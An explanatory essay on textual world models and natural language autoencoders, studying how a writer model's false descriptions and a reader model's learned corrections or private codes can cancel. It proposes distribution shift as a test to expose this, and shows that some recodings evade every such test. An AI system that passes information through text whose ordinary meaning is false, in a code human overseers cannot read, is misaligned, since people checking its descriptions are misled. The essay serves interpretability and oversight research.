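# Using distribution shift to expose cancelling errors in a textual state and its reader

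## What are a textual state and its reader, and how can their errors cancel?

A world model is the part of an AI system that predicts how an environment will change if an agent takes some action. An agent can use it to test a plan in simulation before acting. Classical world models represent the environment as numbers, but some newer ones represent it as text. In these, one component, the writer, turns the history of the environment into a short description called the textual state. A second component, the reader, which is usually a large language model, uses the textual state to predict what will happen next.

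The system needs some summary of the past because most environments are only partly observable, so what the agent sees now does not settle what will happen next. A player in a text adventure sees one room at a time. The current screen does not show whether the door two rooms back is locked, which may depend on something the player did twenty moves ago. The reader could work from the full history instead, but the history grows with every move and much of it is irrelevant. The standard solution is a belief state, which *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes as a probability distribution over the situations the environment might be in, given everything the agent has seen and done. It is not obvious how to write such a distribution in English, so *Agent-BRACE* approximates it with a list of short claims, each labelled on a scale from "confirmed" to "unknown".

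*Textual Belief States for World Models* (Gao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides prediction from history into three steps. A language model first turns the history into a textual state. It then uses that state and the next action to write an updated state. Finally, it uses the updated state and the action to write the observation the player should see. The last two steps serve as the reader, and in this design, called strict mediation, they are not given the history. One of the paper's prompts includes a small example from TextWorld, a generator of text games. The state says that the player is in the kitchen, the fridge is in the kitchen, and the fridge is closed. The next action is "open fridge". The updated state replaces "closed" with "open", and the predicted observation is "You open the fridge."

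Text is awkward to train because a sentence can't be adjusted in small steps the way a number can. People accept this because they can inspect the result. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text world models, describes the output as text that "can be read, edited, verified" and passed back to an agent. It also warns that natural language does little to enforce consistency or completeness. For example, a grammatical description can list an apple as both eaten and in the fridge.

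*State-Space Modeling in Natural Language* applies the approach outside games, to disease progression in clinical notes and to relations between countries in the news. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025) applies it to schoolwork. One model summarises a student's past answers, and another predicts the student's later answers from the summary alone. A teacher can edit the summary before the second model uses it, for instance to add a misconception that came up in class.

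All of this is useful only if the text is true as a person would understand it. One of Berthon and van der Schaar's simulated students has mastered subtraction but fails with negative numbers. The summary of that student lists subtraction as a weakness, "especially with negative results". This is half right, and a teacher who acted on it might well drill the wrong skill.

### State error and reader error

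The ordinary meaning of a textual state is how a competent outsider understands it. A state error is a difference between that meaning and the facts. A reader error is a difference between the reader's prediction and what follows from that meaning.

Finding state errors requires knowing the true facts, which is why much of the work uses simulated worlds. Gao and colleagues take the true facts from the game engine and score the states by overlap with the facts needed to describe the next scene (an F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match). On TextWorld scenes more complex than the simplest, their largest strictly mediated model scored 0.752 on its predicted observations and 0.411 on its states. The lower score reflects missing facts as well as false ones, so it is not a count of state errors, but it is low enough to allow for some. In one of their printed examples, the state lists a cookbook as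 fried, yet the model still predicted the right room.

The state error about the cookbook needed no correcting, because nothing about the next room depends on it. With cancelling errors, also called compensating errors, the prediction does depend on the false part of the text, and a reader error makes up for it.

Reader errors are easiest to see when the text is known to be true. Berthon and van der Schaar gave GPT-4o accurate descriptions of simulated students, and it predicted their answers with 98% accuracy. GPT-4o had never trained with any writer on this task, so it couldn't have learned a writer's habits. Its reader error on those questions was therefore roughly 2%.

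Both definitions depend on a person outside the pair, for whom the words keep the same meaning even when the pair's use of them changes. If the text instead meant whatever the reader took it to mean, a reader that treated "five" as seven would be making no mistake, and neither would the writer, because "five" would be that pair's word for seven. Any pair that predicted well would then have a true text by definition, and there would be nothing to test.

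In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), a speaker model sends a message about one of two images, and a listener model has to pick that image. When the two models trained together with success as the only reward, the listener was right 98% of the time on the harder image pairs. People who received the same messages were right half the time, which is chance. The messages were not English, so anyone reading them would have noticed that something was wrong.

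In a second, more worrying experiment in the same work, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target image, so every message was fluent and true. When only the choosing component learned, the trained listener scored 0.88 and people scored 0.92. When the image-processing networks of both agents learned as well, the listener rose to 0.96 and people fell to 0.88. The human drop is small, and the widening gap is the firmer finding. Training had moved the pair away from the human reading without any false captions. A pair that can also use false wording might move further and could end up with a private code.

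Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove a related result about reasoning traces, the text a language model writes before its answer. If training rewards only the final answer, there is no upper limit on how far the wording of the trace can drift from human language, whereas training on fixed example texts sets a limit. In one of their examples, a small model working on school arithmetic confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. When a wrong trace is followed by a right answer, they infer that the meaning of the trace has shifted. If we keep the ordinary meaning instead, the trace is a false text and the right answer comes from a compensating misreading. They also found that separate training runs, from the same model on the same data, drifted in different ways, so even a model with identical training may be a poor substitute for the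 outside person. The theorem covers what training permits, not what it usually produces, and a reasoning trace is not a description of an environment. Still, a writer and reader rewarded only for the prediction are in much the same position.

The definition of reader error is somewhat imprecise, because it depends on how much general knowledge the outside person may use. They need to know something about fridges to get from "the fridge is closed" to "You open the fridge". How much knowledge to allow is a judgement call, and some disputes about whether a reader has erred will be about where to set that limit.

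### The item-counting example

In an invented text game, the player enters a room and then searches it from top to bottom. The next observation gives the number of items found. The writer counts only the items in plain view, but in training every room has exactly two more out of sight, for example in a closed drawer. For a room with seven items, the textual state is therefore "There are five items in the room." The reader has trained on thousands of such rooms and learned to add two, so it predicts seven.

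The arithmetic is simple enough to write out:

$$\underbrace{7-7}_{\text{prediction error}} = \underbrace{(5-7)}_{\text{state error}} + \underbrace{(7-5)}_{\text{reader error}} = -2+2 = 0$$

For a room of four items, the text contains "two" and the prediction is four. For a room of twenty, the text contains "eighteen" and the prediction is twenty. Every prediction is correct throughout training, even though the text is false in every room.

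The reader adds two as a learned correction, an adjustment for the error the writer usually made in training. Training rewards the prediction, which is right, so it doesn't push either component to change. If the writer alone began to count correctly, the reader would add two to the correct count of seven and predict nine, and training would push the writer back to undercounting.

The sentence in the example describes the whole room, so a person who read the state to check on the system would get the wrong number. "Five items are visible" would have been true, and a reader that predicted seven would have been adding what it had learned about these rooms without contradicting the text.

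### Training distribution and distribution shift

The training distribution is the range of inputs on which the writer and reader trained together, along with how often each kind appeared. For the counting pair, it consists of rooms with two hidden items, in whatever mix of sizes appeared in training. Distribution shift is a change from the training distribution, and the resulting inputs are out of distribution. A shift may introduce new kinds of input or only change how often the existing kinds appear.

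Singh and colleagues trained their system on one kind of TextWorld game, quests, and tested it on two others, treasure hunts and cooking. Their second component is a reader only in a loose sense, because it chooses actions instead of predicting observations, and it sees the latest observation as well as the text. The version with 4 billion parameters succeeded in 88% of quests, 81% of treasure hunts and 69% of cooking games. The same base model without this training managed 61.5%, 65% and 69.5%, so the benefit of training had disappeared on cooking. But with a smaller base model of 3 billion parameters, training raised success at cooking from 2.5% to 58.5%. From success rates like these, we can tell that something has stopped helping, but not whether the fault is in the text or in the component that uses it.

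The proposal is to shift the inputs so that the state's error changes but the reader's learned correction does not, and to use the resulting wrong predictions to find the faulty component. However, a reader with wide general knowledge may answer from that knowledge instead of from the text (knowledge substitution). Its predictions would then stay correct even on unfamiliar inputs, and the false text would go unnoticed.

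### Learning the prior and imitative generalisation

Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, have explored searching for the text that makes its reader predict best. Paul Christiano proposed a version called "learning the prior", and Beth Barnes later explained a simplified form, "imitative generalisation", with an example about dogs.

Suppose a set of labelled photographs shows huskies only on snow, and a new, unlabelled set shows some of them on grass. A neural network trained on the first set may learn the rule that a photograph with a white lower half shows a husky. This rule works perfectly on the first set but fails on the second. Even a person who didn't know what huskies look like would find the rule absurd, and would sooner believe that a husky is a big fluffy dog resembling a wolf.

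The scheme tries to put that human preference to work. It searches for a text $z$ that maximises

$$\log \text{Prior}(z) + \sum_{(x,y)} \log P_{\text{human}}(y \mid x, z)$$

where the sum runs over the labelled photographs $x$ and their labels $y$. The first term is how plausible a person finds the text. The second is how well a person who takes the text as given would predict the known labels. (Asking people every time would be far too slow, so models learn to imitate both judgements.) People then use the winning text to label a sample of the new photographs, and a network learns to imitate them on the rest. The step from snow to grass is a human step, and the network only ever handles photographs like those the people have just labelled.

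The text $z$ is not quite a textual state, since it describes a whole task rather than the history of one environment, but the ingredients are the same. The choice of a human reader was meant to ensure that the text works in its ordinary meaning, which matters a great deal for the counting example. The model that plays the reader is trained to match what a person would predict from $z$, not the correct label, so training doesn't reward it for undoing the errors in $z$. The person can't learn a correction either, because the scheme presents one case at a time. Someone given only the sentence "There are five items in the room" will predict five, which is wrong, so the text scores badly.

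The text can still be false when the reader is human. A person who followed "White ground means husky" would also label every photograph in the first set correctly, and only the plausibility term counts against that rule.

Gao and colleagues drop the fixed reader. They use one set of model weights for both writing and reading, and train all of it, mainly to improve predictions. Berthon and van der Schaar take an intermediate approach. They freeze the reader, a language model with 27 billion parameters, while they train the writer, so the reader cannot learn to correct anything. The writer can still adapt to the reader. If a frozen reader tends to predict too high, text that understates will score best. In their experiment, prediction accuracy rose, and GPT-5 judged the summaries to be closer to the simulated students' true profiles. The rates at which the summaries identified real misconceptions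 and included false ones did not change significantly.

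## Why can accurate predictions come from a false description?

Consistently accurate predictions show that the textual state carries the necessary information, which a text can do without being true. If the reader has only the state and the next action, anything it gets right about the past must have come through the text. Gao and colleagues made this argument precise and tested it.

### What strict mediation proves

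Gao and colleagues compare strict mediation with two other designs. A stateless model predicts directly from the history and writes no state. A leaky model writes a state, but its reader also gets the history.

Write $h$ for the history, $a$ for the next action, $o$ for the next observation and $\hat s$ for the textual state. The state is sufficient if the history adds nothing to the prediction once the state is available:

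$$p(o \mid h, a) = p(o \mid \hat s, a)$$

Proposition 1 is that a strictly mediated model must have a sufficient state if it predicts optimally, meaning that it gives every outcome its true probability after every history. Suppose two histories lead to the same text, but a door is locked in one and open in the other. The reader gets the same input in both cases, so it makes the same prediction, which must be wrong in at least one of them. An optimal model must therefore write different texts for the two histories.

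By Proposition 2, a leaky model can predict optimally even if its text contains no information about the history. The proof uses a writer that produces the same string every time and a reader that predicts from the history. This construction fails under strict mediation, because a reader with a constant text could only predict from the action.

The proof of Proposition 1 has a small gap when the writer picks its text at random. Suppose a monster appears with probability 1/2 after one history and 1/4 after another. The writer always produces text A after the first history, but after the second it produces A half the time and B half the time. The reader predicts 1/2 from A and 0 from B. Averaged over the texts, the prediction is right for both histories, even though A doesn't distinguish them. The problem disappears if the writer always produces its most likely text, as it did in Gao and colleagues'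 evaluation, or if we score the prediction from each text separately.

They do the latter in a further result, which covers models that predict less than perfectly. Let $\epsilon$ be the average distance between the true probabilities and the reader's, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. It splits into two parts:

$$\epsilon = \underbrace{I(o; h \mid \hat s, a)}_{\text{information missing from the text}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(o \mid \hat s, a)\,\|\,p_\theta(o \mid \hat s, a)\big)\big]}_{\text{reader's error, given the text}}$$

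Here $p_\theta$ is the reader's prediction. Neither part can be negative, so the missing information is at most $\epsilon$. A strictly mediated model with small prediction errors must therefore have a nearly sufficient text.

### How Gao and colleagues trained the model

Gao and colleagues train the model with an adapted version of GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several outputs for the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely. In standard GRPO the model writes everything in one continuous passage, so it could still read the history when writing the prediction. They use separate prompts instead. The model samples four states from one history, four updated states from each state, and four predicted observations from each updated state, for 64 predictions in total. A prediction scores well if its facts overlap with those in the real observation. A state's score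 is the average score of all the predictions derived from it.

Of the smaller rewards that shape the text, the support reward matters most here. It is higher when the facts in the predicted observation also appear in the updated state. A program matches these facts by their wording, so the reward encourages states whose words have their ordinary meaning. In the counting game, an updated state containing "five" would earn no support for a prediction of seven. But this reward has only a tenth of the weight of the prediction score, and it compares the state with the model's own prediction, not with the actual facts. It also does not penalize additional false statements.

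When trained on the prediction score alone, without these extra rewards, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.733 on predicting its next observation, against 0.729 with the full set of rewards. Yet most of its states broke the required format. A malformed state isn't necessarily false, but the result shows that the prediction score alone constrains the text very little.

### Equal predictions, unequal states

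The table gives scores for Qwen3-32B, the largest model that Gao and colleagues trained. ScienceWorld is a text game about elementary science experiments. "Facts" is the number of facts the game needs to describe the next scene, so cases with more facts are harder.

| Test | Observation score, strict | Observation score, leaky | State score, strict | State score, leaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld, 4 or more facts | 0.706 | 0.693 | 0.531 | 0.425 |
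| ScienceWorld, 10 or more facts | 0.795 | 0.784 | 0.670 | 0.610 |
| ScienceWorld, 30 or more facts | 0.775 | 0.561 | 0.624 | 0.415 |
| TextWorld, nine steps ahead | 0.601 | 0.497 | 0.247 | 0.142 |
| ScienceWorld, nine steps ahead | 0.798 | 0.694 | 0.501 | 0.263 |

In the top two rows, the strict and leaky models predict almost equally well, but the strict model's states are 25% better on TextWorld and 10% better on ScienceWorld. Comparing only the predictions would miss this difference. The leaky model's states still contain a good deal, so it never reached the extreme of Proposition 2, but the history let it predict well without recording everything in its states.

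The paper's largest one-step improvement in state quality, 57%, comes from a smaller model on the hardest ScienceWorld cases. The strict model's observation score was also twice as high there (0.728 against 0.356). Because the two models didn't predict equally well, this comparison can't show that models with equally accurate predictions can differ in state quality.

In the nine-step tests, the model runs on its own output without any new real observations. A leaky reader learned to rely on the true history, but here the history is filled with its own guesses. The strict reader gets the same kind of input as in training, which is probably why the strict model's advantage grows with the number of steps. At nine steps, the 4-billion-parameter model's state score on TextWorld nearly doubled, but from a low base, rising from 0.106 to 0.210.

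Subtracting the state score from the observation score doesn't give the state error, because the two scores count different sets of facts. For the observation score, a program extracts facts from the predicted and real observations and compares them. The state score uses the game engine's list of facts, which includes exits and the contents of open containers. It also penalizes true facts that aren't needed for the next scene, so a text scores worse for correctly mentioning a locked door two rooms back. Comparing strict with leaky on the same score is still valid.

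### Why a sufficient text can be false

Gao and colleagues list as a limitation of their design that it removes the reader's ability to compensate for the writer's errors. This is right about errors that lose information. If the writer leaves out a locked door, the reader can't put it back. But an error that follows a fixed rule loses nothing. If the writer puts "There are five items in the room" for every room with seven items, and for no other room, a reader that has learned the rule can recover the correct number.

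This works for any text. Take a strictly mediated pair whose text is true, and choose a one-to-one rewording $\pi$, for instance one that swaps "locked" and "open" throughout. Let the new writer produce $\pi(\hat s)$ wherever the old one produced $\hat s$, and let the new reader reverse the swap before it predicts:

$$p_{\theta'}(o \mid \pi(\hat s), a) = p_\theta(o \mid \hat s, a)$$

Every prediction and both parts of $\epsilon$ are the same as before. Only the ordinary meaning has changed, and every statement about a door is now false. If $\pi$ subtracts two from each number, the result is the counting pair. The mathematics allows this because $p(o \mid \hat s, a)$ stands for what actually happens after the writer produces a given string, and the string's English meaning appears nowhere in it. So even perfect prediction under strict mediation puts no limit on state error.

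*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes the same distinction between identifying a state and describing it. A sentence can be enough to pick out one state from all the others and still describe that state incorrectly.

Like Proposition 2, this argument shows that such texts are possible, not that training produces them. There is fairly good reason to expect more accurate texts, because the writer and reader usually start as ordinary language models, which already use "locked" in its usual sense, and they need some pressure to move away from it.

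### Natural language autoencoders

Much of the evidence on what training does comes from a setup closely related to the textual state. As a language model processes a passage, it produces intermediate results called activations, which are long lists of numbers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model, the writer, to describe an activation in English and another, the reader, to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The arrangement is much the same as with a textual state, except that the text describes the inside of a network instead of an environment, and the reader recovers a present state instead of predicting a future one.

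For an activation $h$ and a description $z$, the two models train together to make this error small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{reader}(z)\rVert^2$$

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained. It is 1 if the reader rebuilds activations perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average activation. The pairs trained on Anthropic's Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

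The formula does not require $z$ to be true, or even to be English, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out. The English comes from a separate first stage, in which both models learn from summaries of passages written by Claude. A penalty then keeps the writer close to that style. In some early runs without the first stage, the descriptions became garbled while reconstruction improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French before giving them to the reader. If the choice or order of words had carried hidden information, reconstruction should have become much worse. It became only slightly worse, and the drop did not grow over training. Rewrites that condensed the text or removed contradictions caused a larger drop, but they also removed content.

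If predictions stay accurate after a description is reworded or translated, that is good evidence against a code in the wording but much weaker evidence against a code in the meaning, because these tests preserve the description's meaning even when it is false. For example, if a room with seven items is described as having five, a reader that has learned to add two will still get seven after the description is translated into French.

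Many of the descriptions were false. We can check only the claims about the passage that the network was processing. For the pair trained on Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about named things and 24% of claims about details. The overall rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. A false claim like this may still help the reader because it is related to the passage. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim did the most harm, followed by a related false claim and then an unrelated false one, though the differences were noisy.

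In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained new pairs on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In four pairs that Anthropic had released, between 76% and 93% of claims either contradicted the passage or had no support in it. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, since it may be a reasonable guess about what comes next. It isn't clear why the rate rose in the new pairs but stayed flat in the Claude pairs. The models and the judges were different, and either could matter.

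Lek and colleagues gave the descriptions to another language model, which had never trained with the writer, and asked it to pick the passage's real continuation from ten candidates. It was right 97% to 99% of the time. So an outsider could learn a lot from the descriptions even though most of their claims were unsupported, and the pairs can't have been relying on a private code for everything.

The writer could apparently have been more truthful without losing much. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a reward for claims that a judge model could verify and a penalty for those it could refute. They did this only for a short final phase, because longer use made the text vague and full of hedges. The accuracy of checkable claims rose substantially. The one meaningful loss was that the descriptions less often picked up concepts that the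 experimenters had artificially injected into the network. The false claims were therefore not necessary for reconstruction, which had just not discouraged them enough.

### Starting from false statements

In a much more extreme experiment, researchers trained a pair on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and replaced the usual summaries in the first stage with falsehoods. To get these, they asked Claude to find the important features of each passage and then write related nonsense. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fishing villages in 14th-century Portugal.

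After the first stage, the false-start pair explained 0.33 of the variance, against 0.61 for a pair with a normal start. Joint training then nearly closed the gap, to 0.68 against 0.70. But 99.3% of the claims in the false-start pair's descriptions were still implausible, meaning that a judge model didn't rate them as true of the passage. Most of the normal pair's claims were implausible too, and its share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during joint training.

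The experimenters offer two explanations. One is that the accuracy comes entirely from a few true fragments. Even when told to make everything false, Claude almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and earlier work had found that the part of a description about the last word matters most for reconstruction. A pair that started from only the final paragraph of normal descriptions reached 0.67. If this explanation is right, the reader makes little use of the false claims, and there are no errors to cancel.

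The other explanation, which would be cancellation in the full sense, is that the false claims follow a pattern. Claude makes different false claims about different passages, so they carry information about the passage that the reader can learn to decode.

The 0.67 result makes the true-fragments explanation look sufficient, but it came from a pair with a normal start, so it doesn't show what the false-start reader was using. One could test whether that reader uses the false claims by changing them in a finished description and leaving the last word alone. If reconstruction barely changed, the false claims would be contributing little to it.

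In a companion run, the researchers ended every starting description with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Training removed the sentence within 100 steps, most likely because it was the same every time and so took up space without giving the reader any information. A false statement that varies with the passage can still be informative about it.

### Private codes and an independent reader

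In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) separates the claims a reader uses from those it ignores. The test changes a single claim in a description, for example from "market" to another place, and measures how much worse the reconstruction gets. If it gets worse by more than a set threshold, the claim is called "grounded". This means only that the reader depends on the claim, so a grounded claim can still be false.

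To know for certain which claims were false, Dingeto trained small networks on synthetic stories with slots for a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The writer's description put her at a market with a mirror, yet the reconstruction score was 0.94, where 1 is perfect. Flipping "market" lowered the score by 0.10 and flipping "mirror" lowered it by 0.11, while flipping the true name, "Mia", lowered it by only 0.01. The description also said that Mia went on to paint. Dingeto took the activation before the network reached the activity, so the activation couldn't have contained that information, but flipping "paint" still lowered the score by 0.14. Because that slot in the sentence had nothing to describe, the writer and reader could use it to improve the reconstruction instead.

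Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. In the affected slots, the share of claims the reader depended on was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

Dingeto then replaced the reader with an independent one that had never encountered this pair's descriptions. In the slots with codes, the share of grounded claims fell from between 0.53 and 0.89 to between 0.08 and 0.23. True claims stayed grounded. A reader that was simply worse would have lost both, so the false wording must have been a convention between the writer and its own reader. (The same replacement can help trace a fault to one component.)

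The codes also depended on the writer's input. When Dingeto trained the underlying networks to keep the chosen facts easy to read from their activations, new writers stated those facts truthfully and no codes appeared in any of the five runs. A writer for a text game reads the history itself, where many facts are stated outright. By analogy, I expect codes to be more likely for facts the writer has trouble working out, but nobody seems to have tested this.

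The released Qwen2.5-7B pair, by contrast, scored 0.84 on reconstruction, but the flip test found only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims to be grounded. That figure is a lower bound because the test misses a lot. When the activation was known to contain a topic, the test found it only 28% of the time. Still, other changes to the text also indicate that the reader was relying on the gist. A paraphrase kept 89% of the score, while masking the content words left 4%. Whether most of the details were right or wrong made little difference.

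The firm evidence for private codes comes from small networks with a closed vocabulary, where a few words had to carry all the information. Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text, shows a hint of the same thing: 48% of the words the writer stated were grounded, and only 6% were true. In the larger released pair, false details seem mostly not to have harmed reconstruction, though they would still mislead a person who believed them.

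### Three ways to a right prediction

False details that are irrelevant to the prediction don't need correcting. When a false detail is relevant, the reader can still reach the right answer in three ways.

With a private code, the writer's output changes with the facts, and only its wording is wrong. For example, "mirror" may reliably stand for one object that isn't a mirror. The text contains all the information, but only a reader that has learned the convention can use it.

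With a learned correction, the writer has made a real mistake, and the reader supplies part of the answer. In the counting game, the text doesn't contain the number of hidden items, and the reader adds it out of habit.

In knowledge substitution, the reader answers from general knowledge instead of from the text. Suppose the state says that an ice cube has spent an hour in a hot oven and is still frozen, and the next action is to open the oven. The reader may well predict a puddle. This requires no history with the writer, so an independent reader would probably make the same prediction. Strict mediation limits this substitution, because a reader that ignored the text completely would fail wherever the past matters. The reader can only replace facts that follow from general knowledge together with the true parts of the text. It could not, for example, work out which of twenty drawers holds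 a key.

A private code and a learned correction can be impossible to tell apart in training. Two writers might both produce "five" for a room of seven items, one because it overlooked two items in a drawer and the other because it counted all seven but uses "five" to mean seven. Their texts and the resulting predictions match in every training room, and differ only in a room where the number of hidden items isn't two.

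## Why would cancellation fail on unfamiliar inputs, and when would it survive?

Training makes the two errors cancel only on the inputs it contains. Write $s(x)$ for the state error on an input $x$ and $r(x)$ for the reader error, both as signed numbers, as in the counting game. Training makes this average small:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{training}}\big[(s(x)+r(x))^2\big]$$

The score depends only on the sum of the two errors, so a state-reader pair with no errors scores the same as a pair with errors of −2 and +2, or one with errors of −50 and +50.

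1. On inputs that are common in training, the sum ends up close to zero.
2. Neither error has to be close to zero by itself.
3. On inputs that never occur in training, nothing in this average constrains even the sum.
4. The state error on such an input depends on how the writer's habits apply to the new facts, and the reader error depends on how the reader's habits apply to the new text. Unless something makes the two change together, they will rarely add up to zero.

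Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021) point out in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* that the training distribution doesn't define a right answer for an input that has zero probability in it, so a good fit doesn't guarantee correct answers on such inputs unless the model happens to have suitable built-in tendencies.

Cancellation can also fail on inputs that were rare in training rather than absent. Suppose that 1% of the training rooms in the counting game have nothing hidden, and that the number of visible items gives no clue to which rooms these are. The reader gets "five" from both kinds of room, so its best guess is seven, which is wrong 1% of the time. If half of the test rooms have nothing hidden, the same guess is wrong half the time, or 50 times as often. If no input becomes more than $\rho$ times as common, the average loss can grow by a factor of at most $\rho$,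 so this is the largest increase that a shift of this size can cause. Tavakoli and Bose (2026) prove this bound in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* for the information that a learned summary loses, assuming that the right answer for each input stays the same. When the test includes an input that was absent from training, $\rho$ is infinite and the bound gives no limit. If a pair's errors cancel exactly on every training input, changing how often those inputs occur makes no difference. The original counting pair, trained with two hidden items in every room, would pass a test with any mix of room sizes.

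### The counting pair in other rooms

Now keep the trained pair fixed and let the number of hidden items, $k$, vary. The writer still counts only what is in view, and the reader still adds two:

$$\underbrace{-k}_{\text{state error}} + \underbrace{2}_{\text{reader error}} = \underbrace{2-k}_{\text{prediction error}}$$

For a room with seven items, this gives:

| Hidden items | Number in the text | State error | Prediction | Prediction error |
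|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | 9 | +2 |
| 1 | 6 | −1 | 8 | +1 |
| 2 | 5 | −2 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | −5 | 4 | −3 |

When no items are hidden, the text is true, but the reader still adds two, so the prediction is two too high. When five are hidden, the text's count is five too low, and adding two leaves the prediction three too low. So a wrong prediction can come from a true text, and the prediction error can be smaller than the error in the text.

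A problem similar to the case with nothing hidden occurs in engineered systems where some models take other models' outputs as input. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) show in *Fixes That Fail* that improving one model can make such a system worse as a whole. In one of their examples, two models feed a third and their errors tend to go in opposite directions, so correcting one model's errors leaves the other's with less to offset them. They count only harm that remains after the later model has had a chance to retrain, which excludes the counting pair, because a reader retrained on rooms with nothing hidden would stop adding two. In harder problems, harm can remain because the later model is too simple to use the better input or has too little data to learn how. They also found the effect in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians in stereo images.

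The table assumes that the reader adds two to any number, which training doesn't guarantee. If the training rooms held at most twenty items, the reader may have learned a rule ("add two") or a list that pairs "five" with seven, "six" with eight, and so on up to "eighteen". Both give the right answer in every training room. In a room with 42 items, two of them hidden, the text is "There are forty items in the room." A reader that learned the rule would predict 42, but one that learned the list has no entry for "forty" and might fall back on the word's ordinary meaning. It would then predict 40, which is wrong even though the writer made only its usual mistake. A shift can therefore break the cancellation by changing either component's error.

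### How rare is accidental cancellation?

Researchers who study causation have long disputed a claim similar to the "rarely" in the fourth step of the argument. *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (2026) gives a simple example. One quantity affects another directly, with strength $\alpha_{13}$, and also through an intermediate quantity, with strengths $\alpha_{12}$ and $\alpha_{23}$. If $\alpha_{13} + \alpha_{12}\alpha_{23} = 0$, the two effects cancel and the quantities are uncorrelated, although one causes the other. Many methods for inferring causes from data assume that this doesn't happen, an assumption called faithfulness.

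The usual argument for ruling out exact cancellation is that it occupies zero volume in the space of possible strengths. Weinberger (2017), in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, compares it to hitting a line on a board with an infinitely thin dart. If each strength varies continuously even when the others are held fixed, the probability of exact cancellation is zero. The same would be true of state and reader errors on new inputs if they varied this way, but errors in a count are whole numbers, so they can cancel exactly with nonzero probability. For example, if test rooms have zero to five hidden items, with each number equally common, one room in six still has exactly two, and the prediction for that room is right.

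Near-cancellation is also fairly common. If the two errors vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1, their sum is within 0.1 of zero about 10% of the time. A tester who ignores prediction errors that small would count these cases as passes. More test inputs help only if the errors on them differ, so a hundred rooms with two hidden items each count as a single test for this purpose.

A more serious objection is that cancellation need not be accidental. Weinberger discusses a city that improves its roads, which leads people to drive faster and would cause more deaths. The city hires just enough police officers to offset this. Because the city arranged the cancellation, arguments that exact cancellation is unlikely to occur by chance don't apply. Training similarly adjusts the reader's correction until it matches the writer's mistake.

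Weinberger answers by including whatever coordinates the effects as another variable, and asking whether they would still cancel if that variable took a different value. This is a good way to think about distribution shift. Training set the correction to two because two items were hidden, and the test changes the number of hidden items but leaves the correction at two.

For this to work, the tester has to freeze both components so that they stop coordinating. *When Dependence Disappears* recounts the philosopher Holly Andersen's objection to the thin-dart argument, which is that living systems often keep themselves in balance, so balanced values are much more likely than chance would suggest. A pair that kept training during the test would also rebalance itself. In rooms with five hidden items, the reader would learn to add five, and the predictions would soon be right again.

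Averaging can also hide a failure. In a toy example from *When Dependence Disappears*, the effect of predators on the growth of their prey changes sign between two phases of an ecosystem, so the combined data show almost no relationship. Similarly, if half of the test rooms have nothing hidden and half have four items hidden, the prediction errors are +2 and −2. Their average is zero, although every prediction is wrong. Squaring the errors or taking their absolute values before averaging avoids this.

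### A code that no shift can expose

Some pairs keep cancelling however strange the input is. One example is the pair described earlier, whose writer applies a one-to-one recoding $\pi$ to every text and whose reader reverses it before predicting. If $W(h)$ is the truthful writer's text for history $h$, and $R(t,a)$ is the truthful pair's prediction from text $t$ and action $a$, the recoded pair predicts

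$$R\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(W(h))),a\big) = R(W(h),a)$$

This holds for every history, whether or not it occurred in training, so no change in the inputs can tell the two pairs apart.

Suppose the text always swaps "locked" and "unlocked", and the reader always swaps them back. When the player tries a locked door, the text describes it as unlocked, and the reader predicts that it won't open. If the test moves to a castle with a hundred doors, a new kind of key and a different goal, the text is still false about every door, but the predictions are the same as they would be without the swaps. Any mistakes are also the same, so even a wrong prediction doesn't reveal the swap.

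Predicting further ahead doesn't expose the recoding either. A reader that updates the state before predicting, like Gao and colleagues' reader, can undo the recoding, make the update, and apply the recoding again. Every later state is then the recoded version of the truthful one, and every later prediction matches the truthful pair's.

### Where a learned code breaks

The proof covers a recoding that both components apply to every text. A code learned in training might apply only to the words that training made useful. The codes Dingeto observed in small networks affected only some parts of a sentence.

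A code that can be undone in principle may also be hard to undo in practice. *Rashid* (2026) describes artificial "languages" that replace each letter of a real language with another letter. The replacement loses no information, yet language models could not reverse it even with step-by-step instructions.

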